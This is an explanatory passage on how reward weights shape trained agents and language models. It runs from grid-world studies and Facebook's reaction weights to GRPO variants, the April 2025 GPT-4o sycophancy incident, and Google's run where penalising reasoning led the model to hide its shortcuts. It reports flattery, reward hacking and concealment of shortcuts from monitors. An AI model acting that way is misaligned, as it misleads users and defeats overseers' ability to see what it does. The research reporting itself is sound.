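The kind of error seems to matter more than either side acknowledges. Among Pan and colleagues' proxies, one of the four with wrong weights did harm, compared with four of the five that used the wrong measure or scope. Nine hand-made cases are too few to establish a rate, but the pattern fits the limit on the loss. A moderately wrong weight usually does little harm if the outcome can happen only a few times, but an outcome that the agent can repeat forever, or that has no weight at all, can be disastrous even if every other weight is right.

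*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* acknowledges that most published cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective, but it argues that competence makes reward hacking dangerous. A weak coding agent at an electricity company would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone bring down the grid, while a far more capable one could find extreme ways to score well on the same flawed reward. Under the paper's assumptions, making a fixed reward safe for such an agent would take an impractical amount of information about what people want, but limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found show the same pattern on a small scale, since the smaller networks did acceptable work with rewards that the larger ones exploited.

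## Revising the reward after watching the agent

Few designers can predict sudden drops like these, so most work by trial and error. They write some weights, train an agent, watch what it does, then adjust the weights and train again. The eight driving teams that replied to Knox and colleagues worked this way. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

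Trial and error catches large faults. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they think designers would probably have noticed one and retuned the weights. Smaller faults can survive, because designers see only what one algorithm learns in a short test. Knox and colleagues suspect that the final agent usually trains longer than the test agents. A short test would have missed the late drop in Pan and colleagues' Atari task, for example.

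### Rewards fitted to one learner

Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward function that works for one learner also works for another. They used a version of the Hungry Thirsty grid with episodes of 200 steps. The objective was again to avoid hunger, and each reward function again assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Choosing each number from nine values between −1 and 1 gives 6,561 reward functions. The researchers dropped those that plainly favoured standing at the water and trained ten agents on each of the remaining 5,196 in every setting.

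They then ranked the reward functions by how well the agents did and compared the rankings between settings. The correlation between two rankings (Kendall's τ) is 1 if every pair of reward functions keeps its order and about 0 if half of them do. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, so about 54 per cent of pairs kept their order. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates, gave 0.11, or about 56 per cent.

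The discount factor is a debatable test, because changing it also changes what the agent maximises. At γ = 0.5, the lowest value tested, a meal nine steps away counts for 0.2 per cent of its value, so one would expect different rewards to work best. That objection doesn't apply to the learning rate. Noise probably explains some of the disagreement, since ten runs give only a rough average, but it can't explain the largest gaps. In 1,000 further runs with one reward function, agents avoided hunger in about 3 per cent of steps at γ = 0.99 and 24 per cent at γ = 0.8.

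Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues trained four common algorithms on each of 107 reward functions that experts had written by hand. In five of the six possible pairs of algorithms, the two algorithms did best with different reward functions. The exception was PPO and A2C, which both did best with the plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Researchers who tune a reward with one algorithm and then use it to compare several will therefore tend to favour the algorithm they used for tuning.

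### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people from four US universities, more than half of them doctoral students, choose the four numbers, an algorithm and its settings. Each participant had an hour and was paid $40, plus $10 if their agent was among the ten best. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward, but all except one participant added shaping. Participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average.

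The researchers then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward function, using the participant's own discount factor, so that poor learning would not affect the result. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the reward functions led to the correct best policy. When they were in opposite corners, only 47 per cent did. A reward function was supposed to work wherever the food and water were, so 53 per cent of the experts had failed to specify a task set on a grid of 16 or 36 squares.

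Many participants had also tried a better reward function than the one they submitted. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 who had tried several and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Fifteen of them (68 per cent) had tried another that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant tried a reward function under which agents avoided hunger for 138,092 steps during training, then submitted one under which they avoided it for 1,031 steps with the same algorithm.

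Booth and colleagues count these 15 as having overfitted their rewards to their own algorithm or settings. The test is loose, because it includes algorithms that the participant may never have used and sets the threshold for "clearly better" at 20,000 steps out of a possible million. The finding that 53 per cent wrote an invalid reward is firmer, because it doesn't depend on the choice of learning algorithm.

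### Scoring situations instead of totals

The main cause of the invalid rewards was that participants scored each situation by how good it seemed. In all, 83 per cent of them said something along these lines. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should get 1, that being both was worst and should get −1, and that being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger. This person submitted the following numbers:

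| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

This is a reasonable ranking of situations, but the algorithm adds the numbers up over time, so the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

To see why, suppose food and water are in opposite corners of the smaller grid, nine steps apart. An animal that stays at the water is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns about 0.3 a step. If it goes to eat and doesn't get thirsty on the way, it earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 while walking. It then earns 1.0 a step while eating, and thirst returns after ten steps on average, so eating earns about 10. The animal then walks back, thirsty and soon hungry again, for nine steps at about −1 each. The trip earns roughly 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 in 28 steps, or 0.13 a step, less than half what the animal earns by staying at the water. Most trips go worse, because about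 three times in five the animal gets thirsty before it reaches the food.

The 0.3 rewards the agent for standing at the water, although a hungry step has no value in this task, and the −1 penalizes the agent whenever it returns for a drink. Another participant noticed the second problem and said the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too large, because the agent would incur it on the way back to the water.

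Only 30 per cent of participants said anything about how rewards accumulate. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect reward at the water instead of looking for food. The reward function this person submitted still gave 0.5 for that state. The function worked when food and water were close together and failed when they were far apart.

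The study covers one small task, and most participants were students. Still, they knew exactly how success would be measured, an advantage that designers often lack.

### When a change is justified

Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of revision. Shaping is part of the method for solving the task, so designers may tune a shaping reward as they like, provided they keep it separate from the true reward. They may also change the true reward if watching the agent has changed their understanding of what a good outcome is.

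Suppose a designer watches a self-driving car brake hard at every light and realises that the reward function ignores the passengers' comfort. Adding a term for comfort corrects the statement of what the designer wants. Suppose instead that the car refuses to leave its parking space, and the designer halves the crash penalty to get it moving. The designer still minds crashes as much as before, so this change alters the task to suit the learner.

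Both changes look the same in a table of weights. A designer unsure which kind they are making can ask whether they would make the same change with a different algorithm.

### Choosing what to watch

Watching an agent can change a designer's mind only about situations that come up in testing. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that looks for situations where the current weights are likely to fail. As in inverse reward design, the program treats the stated weights as evidence of what the designer wants. It uses this evidence to choose the next test.

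The program keeps 500 candidate sets of weights, each a guess at the designer's intentions. It draws 64 possible test environments and estimates how much the designer's response to each would narrow down the candidates:

information gain = H(before the response) − expected H(after the response)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is high when many candidates are about equally likely and zero when only one is left. If all the candidates lead to the same behaviour in an environment, testing there gives no information gain. The designer sees the environment with the highest gain, revises the weights until the behaviour there looks right, and then receives the next environment.

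In the test task, a simulated car had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. Fourteen robotics experts, all from the researchers' own institution, set six weights and revised them over four rounds, using roads chosen by the program, roads chosen at random, and roads that looked hardest because the obstacles were close. He and Dragan counted how often the resulting cars broke any of seven rules on new roads, including rules against collisions, speeding and leaving the road. The weights revised on the program's roads led to the fewest violations.

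Some of the roads it chose did not look difficult. On one nearly empty road, the current weights led the car to crash. On others, the car narrowly missed an obstacle without breaking any of the seven rules, so a search for rule violations would not have found these cases.

For each proposal, the program has to plan 32,000 drives, one for every candidate on every road. This took about four minutes in a simple simulator. If the car had to learn each drive by reinforcement learning, the same step would take 32,000 training runs, and He and Dragan leave open how to avoid this. The program can also propose only situations that are in its supply of test environments.

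### Language models that revise the reward

Researchers have also tried to automate this revision. In an early attempt, Singh and colleagues searched through thousands of reward functions. Later programs evolved reward formulas or tuned the weights of fixed terms. Since 2023, language models have written and revised reward functions too.

In *Eureka* (2023), a language model reads a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, then writes several reward functions as short programs. A policy trains on each one, and a separate measure of success scores the results. The language model then receives the best reward function, along with feedback on the training, and writes the next batch.

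*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, gives the example of a simulated robot that had to press a button. A language model wrote eight reward functions in one round. The policy trained on the best of them succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts, and the policy trained on the worst never succeeded. According to the paper, rewards from such systems typically far surpass those that people write.

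The paper also compares six published methods, including Eureka, under matched conditions on the BIRD benchmark. Five of the methods trained 40 policies in each search, and the sixth trained four. REvolve, which keeps many candidate reward functions instead of refining only the best one, did best on three of the four groups of simulated robot tasks. None of the other five was consistently better than the rest.

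Most of the ideas that distinguish such methods made little difference. The researchers tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, including several of their own, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of a policy that earned the most reward during training, instead of the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- scoring candidates by success at the task
- showing the language model the previous four turns of its work

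A small search over simple choices like these produced two new methods, which ranked first and second overall.

Later rounds of revision brought smaller gains. Most of the reward functions were weighted sums, and the paper suggests that the later rounds mainly tuned the coefficients and changed little of the structure. In a separate test of Eureka, the researchers divided 16 candidate reward functions between rounds in different ways, from a single batch with no feedback to 16 successive revisions. The division made little difference on seven of ten tasks. On the other three, which were harder, the single batch did worst, so feedback seems to help when the first attempts fail.

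Revision also didn't bring the rewards closer to the ones people had written for the same tasks. The researchers measured this with EPIC, the distance between reward functions described earlier. Among the 40 combinations of four methods and one group of ten tasks, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. This did not seem to matter for the results. Rewards closer to the human-written ones did not reliably produce better policies, so quite different weights can evidently lead to equally good scores.

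### High scores for strange behaviour

Someone still has to supply the score used to choose the best reward function. Most of these methods use a measure that comes with the benchmark. On the walking and crawling tasks, this was a reward function that people had written by hand, which the paper calls the reference reward.

Two of the paper's authors watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated whether each had completed its task and whether it had moved naturally. In nine of the 67 clips of walking and crawling, the policy earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The simulated humanoids flailed their limbs. To check whether training alone explained this, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned about as much, so the reference reward was at fault.

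An odd gait may not matter to someone who only wants the robot to arrive, but a policy for scratching a patient's itch had a more serious fault. It earned at least 75 per cent of its reference reward, yet at one point it pressed the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

The ratings came from only two people, both of them authors, so they are weak evidence about what people in general would find natural. The two agreed fairly well on whether a task was complete (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54). For walking and crawling, though, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. The simulator measured the force on the patient's arm, so that result didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

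Some methods replace the benchmark's score with ratings from a model that judges video of the behaviour, but video doesn't show contact force. On policies with high benchmark scores, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human raters' scores differed by about 0.23. The model was least accurate on these policies, which are the most important ones to tell apart in a search.

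### Facebook's reaction weights

Facebook has repeatedly revised the weights in its News Feed ranking formula. These weights affect which posts appear higher in a user's feed and are not a reward for training an agent. But Facebook's staff, like reward designers, had to decide how much each outcome should count, watch what happened and change the numbers.

In 2017 Facebook announced that emoji reactions such as "love", "sad" and "angry" would count "a little more than Likes", as Search Engine Journal reported. Leaked documents later showed that they counted five times as much as Likes. Facebook gave them more weight because choosing an emoji takes an extra step, which seemed to show that a post had made a stronger impression, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of an investigation by The Washington Post. One employee asked whether the change would favour controversial posts over agreeable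 ones.

Facebook extended the point system in 2018. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the plan dates from December 2017, when people were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the company publicly said the change was meant to improve users' well-being, while internal documents also gave the fall in engagement as a reason. The new measure, called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), gave a like 1 point, a reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers for how closely the people involved were connected.

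By the company's own measures, this partly worked. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. But many users told Facebook in surveys that their feeds had got worse, and publishers and political parties began writing posts to suit the formula. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative.

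Some of the trouble came from what the formula measured. According to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, when a user commented on a post to complain about it, Facebook counted the comment as a meaningful interaction and then showed the user more posts like it. In November 2019, a Facebook researcher reported that shares and "angry" and "haha" reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation and false health claims. By January 2020, according to a memo from that month, Facebook had cut the weight of "angry" from 5 to 1.5. It cut the weight to zero that September.

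Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that Facebook gave all the new emojis the same weight, although some accounts gave the impression that it had singled out anger for promotion. The Cato Institute adds that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", which gave "love" far more influence overall. The correction is fair, but a ranking depends on the differences between posts. At the 2017 weights, 20 angry reactions counted as much as 100 likes, so they could lift a divisive post above a better-liked one however common "love" was on other posts.

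Facebook also tried to demote bad posts by halving their scores. Nieman Lab reports that a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put them at the top of a feed.

The formula also gave extra weight to posts likely to attract comments and shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced that weight for political and health information, after early tests showed that this cut the spread of false content. Staff proposed doing the same more widely. According to an internal memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the total from the formula, so Facebook was using the formula's own output to decide whether to correct it.

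Facebook's decision to cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero meets Knox and colleagues' standard for a justified revision, because the staff had learned that an angry reaction was poor evidence of a meaningful interaction. Nieman Lab reports that Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their level of activity did not change.

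## Weighted rewards in training language models

Developers of language models use sums similar to Facebook's formula, but to change what a model writes rather than to rank posts that people have already written. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gives a model a prompt, rates the responses, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The ratings come from several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI writes that the set of signals, "and their relative weighting", shapes how the model behaves after training.

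Here the language model is the policy, and a whole answer usually earns one reward. A designer might combine the scores like this:

R = 1 × correctness + 3 × safety + 0.1 × style

Some scores come from automatic checks, such as comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running code against tests. Others come from a learned reward model. To build one, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a neural network to give the preferred answer a higher score.

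A learned reward model also contains trade-offs, such as how much politeness makes up for an error, but nobody has written them down. To find them, a designer would have to write pairs of answers that differ in known ways and compare their scores. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, add that a learned model may become less reliable when outputs drift away from the kind it learned from, whereas anyone can trace the result of an automatic check to a specific property of the output. Developers can also use both by adding the learned score as one more term in the weighted sum.

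### Four answers to one prompt

Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward R with the rest of the group:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's rewards spread around their mean. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

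Suppose four answers are all safe, but only two are correct.

| Answer | Correctness (weight 1) | Safety (weight 3) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 |

Safety adds 3 to every reward, and subtracting the mean removes it. The advantages would be the same if the safety weight were 0 or 300. This is reasonable for one prompt, since all four answers are equally safe, but it means the largest weight in the formula has no effect on this update.

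If answer 3 were unsafe, the rewards would be 4, 3, 1 and 3, and the advantages about 1.15, 0.23, −1.61 and 0.23. Answer 3 would go from one of the two most encouraged answers to the only discouraged one. The weight of 3 therefore matters only for prompts that produce both safe and unsafe answers. If such prompts are rare, safety has little influence on training, and adding prompts likely to elicit unsafe answers may increase that influence more than raising the weight would.

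Dividing by the standard deviation distorts the weights in another way. Suppose all four answers to a different prompt are correct and safe, but only two have good style. The rewards differ by 0.1, but the advantages are again +1 and −1, so a style difference worth 0.1 on this prompt pushes the model as hard as a correctness difference worth 1 on the other. The written weights still determine which answer to a given prompt ranks highest, but not how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

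Within a group, a term's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its spread, much as a swing weight depends on the range of an outcome. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on training a model to turn music into programs, warns that terms with high variance can dominate the total even when the others have substantial weights. In one common set-up for teaching models to use software tools, the format score is 0 or 1 and the correctness score runs from −3 to 3. Adding them with equal weights makes a full swing in correctness count six times as much as a full swing in format.

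### Standardising each score separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that GRPO also loses information about how much better one answer is than another. Suppose two answers are each scored on two pass-or-fail checks. If one answer fails both checks and the other passes one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 (using the sample standard deviation). The advantages are the same if the better answer passes both.

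Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), standardises each score within the group first, then multiplies by the weights and adds:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

An answer that passes both checks gets 1.41 and one that passes only one gets 0.71, before a last step rescales the totals across all the prompts in the batch. A score from −3 to 3 no longer outweighs a score from 0 to 1 just because its range is wider. Safety still has no effect on the group of four safe answers, because all four have the same safety score.

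GDPO doesn't preserve exchange rates either. Suppose a group has 16 answers, half of them correct and one of them unsafe, with the same weights of 1 for correctness and 3 for safety. Standardising magnifies the safety difference because unsafe answers are rare in the group, so being unsafe counts about six times as much as being wrong instead of three times. A designer might welcome this for safety, but standardising would also magnify a rare lapse in style.

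Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool use, averaging five training runs for each method. A small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, reached 32.8 per cent accuracy with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO. It used the correct format 80.7 per cent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. The gains from GDPO were smaller for a model with 3 billion parameters. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the small model never produced the correct format.

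### When halving a weight changes little

Liu and colleagues also trained models to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Each answer earned 1 point for being correct and 1 point for staying within the limit. With either method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness dropped.

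A larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, became less accurate when trained to keep its answers within a length limit. Before this training, it solved 55.4 per cent of problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and 85.6 per cent of its answers exceeded the limit. GRPO cut the share of overlong answers to 2.1 per cent but reduced accuracy to 50.2 per cent. GDPO did better on both measures, with 0.2 per cent of answers overlong and 53.1 per cent accuracy.

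A designer who cares more about correctness would lower the weight on length. When Liu and colleagues lowered it to 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers moved by no more than 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They explain that a model tends to maximise the easier reward first, whatever the weights. GRPO's normalisation probably contributes too. When every answer to a hard problem is wrong, the rewards differ only by length, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so length has the same effect at any positive weight.

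Rewarding length only when the answer was also correct worked better.

| Answer | Separate rewards | Length counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

With this rule and GDPO, AIME accuracy rose to 57.7 per cent, above its starting point, and 12.3 per cent of answers were too long. A group of wrong answers no longer pushed the model towards brevity. The weight on length also began to work as expected. As Liu and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.25, the number of overlong answers rose steadily. The rule resembles a tiered reward, since no amount of brevity can make up for a wrong answer.

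### Weights that follow the spread

The spread of a score also changes during training. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool-use run in which correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while format was only starting to improve. Once a model has nearly mastered a skill, the remaining differences in that score may be mostly due to chance.

He and colleagues illustrate the problem with four answers. The first score has nearly levelled off and varies by about 0.03 around its mean. On the second score, only answer 1 has earned anything, which puts it 0.03 above the mean. By chance, answer 1 is 0.03 below the mean on the first score, so the two differences cancel and its GRPO advantage is zero. Answer 2, which was just lucky on the first score, gets the highest advantage, 1.63. GDPO can fail in a similar way, because it stretches small chance differences to the same scale as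 real ones.

Their remedy, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), published in June 2026, recalculates the weights at every step from each score's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean:

weight of score k = CVₖ / (the sum of all the CVs)

If the whole batch looked like those four answers, the second score would get about 99 per cent of the weight, and answer 1 would rank first.

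SAW brought mostly small gains. The tool-use figures below are overall accuracy, and a language model marked the summaries out of 20.

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, 1.5B model | 32.55% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| Tool use, 3B model | 36.27% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.62% |
| Summaries, 1.5B model | 18.20 | 18.80 | 18.80 | 19.07 |

GDPO alone did worse than GRPO on the 3B model, so the advantage it showed in Liu and colleagues' tests does not hold in every case. SAW added less than 3 per cent to training time, though the tests by He and colleagues used it with only two scores at a time.

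SAW's weights reflect what the model is still learning rather than what the designer values. Designers can multiply in their own priorities, but the automatic factor may outweigh them. Suppose 99 per cent of answers are safe and 50 per cent are correct. The coefficients of variation are about 0.1 and 1, so safety gets 9 per cent of the automatic weight. If the designer ranks safety three times as high as correctness, the combined weights are about 0.27 for safety and 0.91 for correctness. A correct but unsafe answer then gets a higher reward than a safe but wrong one, contrary to the designer's priorities. Treating small variation as noise makes sense for a score that varies by chance, but the purpose of a safety score may be to detect rare unsafe answers.

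### Points on a rubric

Many tasks have no single correct answer, so developers use a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. The points make the developers' priorities explicit. He and colleagues gave each summary up to 10 points for quality and up to 10 for conciseness, so a summary can make up for losing two points for quality by gaining two for conciseness.

Rombach and colleagues used a much more detailed rubric to train models to draw business processes. The models had to turn a description, such as how a company handles an order, into a diagram in a standard notation called BPMN. An existing framework, which all three researchers had helped to write, scores each diagram on 38 measures in three groups:

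| Quality | What it covers | Measures | Share of the reward per measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Whether the diagram follows the notation's rules | 16 | 2.1% |
| Pragmatic | Whether people can easily read it | 15 | 2.2% |
| Semantic | Whether it matches a reference diagram | 7 | 4.8% |

The syntactic rules come from the notation's specification and general modelling practice. The thresholds for the pragmatic measures, such as the number of elements and how densely lines connect them, come from earlier research. The framework averages the measures in each group, and the equal-weight reward then averages the three groups. These two steps determine the values in the last column. A semantic measure counts more than twice as much as a syntactic one only because its group is smaller.

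The same arithmetic produces trade-offs that perhaps nobody intended. Completely failing one syntactic rule lowers the reward by 0.021, while moving one pragmatic measure from its worst grade to its best raises it by 0.022. A diagram can therefore break a rule and more than make up for it by having fewer elements. Even when every item in a rubric comes from published standards, somebody has to decide how much weight to give each one.

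### Equal weights against 3:1:1

In July 2026, Rombach and colleagues reported the effects of changing the weights on the three qualities. They trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, with a method related to GRPO that compared four diagrams for each description. One reward weighted the three qualities equally, and three others each gave one quality three times the weight of either of the other two. An output that did not produce a valid diagram earned −1.

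The main runs started from models already trained on example diagrams. This table compares each model's score on a quality when the reward weighted all qualities equally and when it emphasised that quality.

| Quality | Llama, equal | Llama, emphasised | Qwen, equal | Qwen, emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 0.926 | 0.662 | 0.888 | 0.881 |
| Pragmatic | 0.934 | 0.813 | 0.923 | 0.946 |
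| Semantic | 0.594 | 0.564 | 0.567 | 0.548 |

The researchers could not steer Llama, which got worse on each quality they emphasised. With the syntactic emphasis, it came to produce similar, mostly rule-breaking diagrams whatever the description. With the semantic emphasis, only 38 of its 105 test outputs were valid, compared with 102 under equal weights. Qwen improved only on pragmatic quality, and its syntactic score fell to 0.812 in the same run. All three emphases moved Qwen towards simpler, more readable diagrams, even the two that emphasised other qualities.

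Rombach and colleagues suggest that the spread of scores is part of the reason. When one quality carries 60 per cent of the weight, the ranking of the four diagrams depends mainly on that quality. If the diagrams barely differ on it, the ranking is close to noise. They also think that simplicity is the easiest quality for a model to improve, so training drifts towards it.

The paper recommends equal weights as the default, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because each setting was trained only once. As a check, the researchers also ran a second, mathematically identical implementation of the equal-weight reward, and Llama's syntactic score was 0.869 instead of 0.926. That gap is about as large as some of the effects the paper attributes to the weights, though much smaller than the drop to 0.662.

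Equal weights also did less well for models that had not first been trained on example diagrams. Without that training, Llama scored higher on each quality when the reward emphasised it than under the main equal-weight reward, though only 26 of its outputs were valid when the emphasis was on syntactic quality. Qwen reached the study's highest syntactic score, 0.928, when the reward emphasised semantic quality. The results support testing weights on each model more than they support using equal weights in general.

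The penalty for invalid output also had an unplanned effect. When the researchers changed it from −1 to 0, Llama's scores hardly changed, but Qwen began to use nearly the same simple template for every description. The template satisfied about 12 of the 16 syntactic rules and scored 0.964 on pragmatic quality. Rombach and colleagues think the penalty had kept the diagrams varied, because different processes need different structures to be valid.

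### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Adding a term to a reward can change its balance even if the other weights stay the same. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

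OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

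Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but changes can combine to reverse which answer the reward favours. Suppose the primary signal puts a candid answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and two changes each shift the comparison by 0.6 towards flattery. Either change alone leaves the candid answer 0.4 ahead, but together they put the flattering answer 0.2 ahead. In its account, OpenAI doesn't give the actual weights and calls its explanation an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the user ratings were to blame.

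OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the model's flattery. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The user trial had much the same bias as the new reward signal, because both relied on what users liked. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured flattery, and OpenAI released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

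### A penalty on the wrong text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out how a model reached its result. According to Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts here are forms of reward hacking, ways of scoring well without doing the task properly.

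Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, the model's written mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

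Suppose a reward function adds 1 for passing a task and subtracts 2 for mentioning a shortcut in the reasoning, and that honest work passes 30 per cent of the time.

| Behaviour | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | −1 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 |

The designer meant to discourage shortcuts, but the penalty applies only when the model mentions one. Raising the penalty to 20 would therefore lower only the reward in the middle row. The unmentioned shortcut would still earn the most, so no weight on this penalty could make honest work the best policy.

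Google also examined a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from view, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in the other run. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

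## Whether a trained system adopts the priorities in its reward

Google's penalty changed what the model wrote about shortcuts but didn't stop it from taking them. That penalty was applied to the wrong text, but a reward for the right behavior raises a similar problem. An agent trained with a weight of 10 on winning and 1 on kills may come to win almost every match, but that wouldn't show that it values winning, much less that it values a win as much as ten kills.

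### Turner's argument

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that people misread what reward does. Turner had in mind methods that adjust the policy directly, including the one that trained OpenAI Five. After each action, such a method changes the network roughly like this:

change = step size × advantage × (the direction that makes the action more likely)

The advantage is how much better things went than expected. Reward affects the training update only through the advantage, which acts as a multiplier. All else equal, a win worth 10 strengthens the actions that led to it ten times as much as a kill worth 1 does. The 10 is not stored anywhere in the network, and a trained agent would keep choosing actions the same way if someone deleted the reward function.

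In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, which are presumably those that recognise trash and reach for it. If the robot later works out that the button causes these changes, it has no particular reason to press it, because it was never rewarded for decisions about the button. Pressing it would also train the robot to press the button, and less trash would reach the can.

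One objection is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, an agent that heads for red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible.

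Another objection is that reinforcement learning has been proven to find the best policy eventually. Turner replies that those proofs hold only under conditions that real systems don't meet, such as very thorough exploration. A person whose brain met them would inevitably take any sufficiently rewarding drug, even one available only on the other side of the world.

Turner concludes that a reward function determines which behaviours training strengthens, and by how much, rather than describing how good outcomes are. A designer's weights can do both, but they affect the agent only through the behaviours they strengthen.

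### A correct reward for a coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed how far an agent's apparent goal can differ from a correct reward. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin past enemies and obstacles. Reaching the coin earned 10 and everything else earned 0, so the reward matched exactly what the designers wanted. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, and the coin was always at the right-hand end.

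Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a simple program that only moved right and jumped at random. They attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill with obstacles. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

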